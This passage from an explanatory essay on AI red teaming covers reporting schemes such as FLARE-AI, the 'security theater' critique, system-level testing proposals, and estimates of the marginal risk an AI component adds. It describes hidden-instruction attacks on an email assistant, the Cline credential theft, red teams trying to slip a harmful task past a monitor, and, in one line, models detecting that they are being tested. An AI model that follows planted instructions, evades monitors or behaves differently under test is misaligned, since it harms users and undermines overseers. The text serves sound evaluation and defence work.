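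Much of the dispute mixes the question of who should test a system with the question of who should receive reports about it. The two sides are fairly close on testing. Sinha and colleagues would accept an AI red team with added security experts, and the Cloud Security Alliance article calls for a dedicated AI team that includes security professionals. The makers of the email assistant could use one team, with one set of rules, to test for leaks and unwanted actions, but they would still need other experts to judge harmful advice.

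FLARE-AI is a promising compromise on reporting because it provides a form designed for AI flaws without requiring an entirely new set of institutions. Users can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. Longpre and colleagues built it with established security organisations, including CERT and MITRE, and with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The charge of "security theater"

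*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Three of the five researchers also worked on the later paper that proposes merging the two fields, so these critics want to improve red teaming rather than reduce it.

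One study examined six public red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold the model. Specific examples of the behaviour were published for only three. Details of the fixes were often missing, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems.

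Time limits also affected the results. Crowdworkers usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Risks that took more effort could go untested. Two exercises with more resources lasted six or seven months before release.

Feffer and colleagues found that more of the research papers covered risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, than risks that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only the first kind and 19 only the second.

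A developer may fix a problem and then release the model safely, so the lack of blocked releases doesn't prove that the red teaming was theater. In all six cases, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The cases are now several years old. But the danger behind the criticism is real. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and an outside team may lack the power to enforce that recommendation.

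Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for each stage of an exercise. Before testing, the organisers should decide how much risk is acceptable, and afterwards they should say who is responsible for the fixes. For example, the makers of the email assistant could decide in advance not to release it if it sends a confidential file to an outsider in any test. If no possible result would change the company's plans, the exercise probably only makes the system look safer, even if the testers are very good.

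### Proposals for testing whole systems

Two papers from 2025 propose different ways to test more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides red teaming into two levels. Micro-level red teaming tests the model, while macro-level red teaming covers seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

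At the inception stage, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI. During design, it looks at how parts might interact unexpectedly and how people might rely too much on the system. Such an early review could have helped in the Cline case, where it might have raised the question of whether sorting problem reports required an agent that could run commands.

The macro-level approach includes management, lawyers and the organisation's incentives. Feffer and colleagues criticise red teaming for being vague, among other faults, and this breadth could make it vaguer. However, Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation must track, rank and fix each problem, then check the fix, or the exercise becomes performative.

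Wang and colleagues want tests to have narrower goals. They distinguish a model from a product built on it, and a product from the system that includes its users, staff and monitoring. They argue that red teams should test whether a product breaks its own written safety rules, because the same output may be fine in a tool for novelists but unacceptable in a maths tutor for children. Red teams should also look for harms that the rules leave out.

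Testers would examine how well the company notices and responds to an attack. A monitor could review a whole series of actions, which might reveal harm that no single action shows. The company could also ban users who keep making harmful requests. The red team would test the monitor by trying to complete a harmful task unnoticed. Monitoring and bans are much more useful against harm that builds up slowly than against a single action that can do irreversible damage before anyone responds.

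The email assistant's makers could use both proposals. They could ask the questions about inception and design while the plan is still easy to change, and then test the finished assistant against specific rules.

### From a finding to an estimate of marginal risk

A red-team finding shows that a route to harm exists. To estimate how much risk the AI component adds, a company also needs to know how often people would try that route, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do. It then has to estimate the same things for the baseline. For each version of the system, the expected loss is:

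R = sum over all routes of (attempts × success rate × loss per success)

The marginal risk is R with the AI component minus R without it. Here is an example with invented annual figures:

| Version and route | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the assistant: stolen password | 200 | 2% | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| With the assistant: hidden instruction | 1,000 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
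| Without the assistant: stolen password | 250 | 2% | $50,000 | $250,000 |

The total expected loss is $300,000 a year with the assistant and $250,000 without it, so the marginal risk is $50,000 a year. That is only half the expected loss from hidden instructions, because some attackers use them instead of trying to steal a password. A red team that tested hidden instructions might have measured the 0.5%, but the other figures in the table have to come from other sources.

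Even the success rate measured in a test may not hold for real attacks. Wang and colleagues list several reasons, including differences in skill, resources and motivation between testers and real attackers. The test environment may also be too simple, or the model may detect that it is being tested. They recommend that researchers discuss this gap when they report results.

Estimating the number of attempts requires evidence from outside the exercise, such as the company's logs and records of attacks on similar products. Logs can miss attacks that nobody noticed, and a new product may have no logs.

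Severity can be just as uncertain. The Cline case caused almost no actual harm, but an attacker could have used the stolen credential to deliver malware to every user who installed the new version. A company that bases its estimate only on what happened will probably set it too low, while one that always assumes the worst possible use will set it too high.

### Testing the baseline in the same way

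The baseline needs a test with the same goal, but the attack can differ. Hidden instructions won't work on an email program without AI, so testing both versions with only that attack will make the AI component seem responsible for all the danger. In a fairer test, attackers have the same time and resources against both versions and try to get the price list by any permitted means. Against the version without AI, they might try a fake login page.

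Such a test has to be large. Suppose that attackers get the price list in 12 of 40 attempts with the assistant and 8 of 40 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the assistant might have reduced the risk. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the company would need about 570 independent attempts on each version. An exercise with a handful of testers can find a new route of attack, but it can rarely measure a difference of this size.

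None of these sources compared attacks on the same product with and without AI. Neither Microsoft's three-stage operation nor the drone wargame included a version without AI. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied all evaluated generative models, so they didn't measure what those models add to a larger product. Lee and colleagues compared bid assessment with and without AI, but they measured the consistency of decisions and had no attackers. CyberCX and Cobalt compared their findings in AI systems with their findings in other software.

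A full comparison may be too expensive for many companies. For each finding, they can still ask whether an attacker could have reached the same goal without the AI component. In the drone wargame, perhaps half of the attacks, including jamming the radio, draining a battery and causing a collision in bad weather, would also threaten a swarm without AI. The decoy is harder to classify, because a human guard might also leave a post to investigate something strange. Sorting findings this way doesn't produce a number, but it can stop a company from blaming the AI component for every weakness the red team finds.
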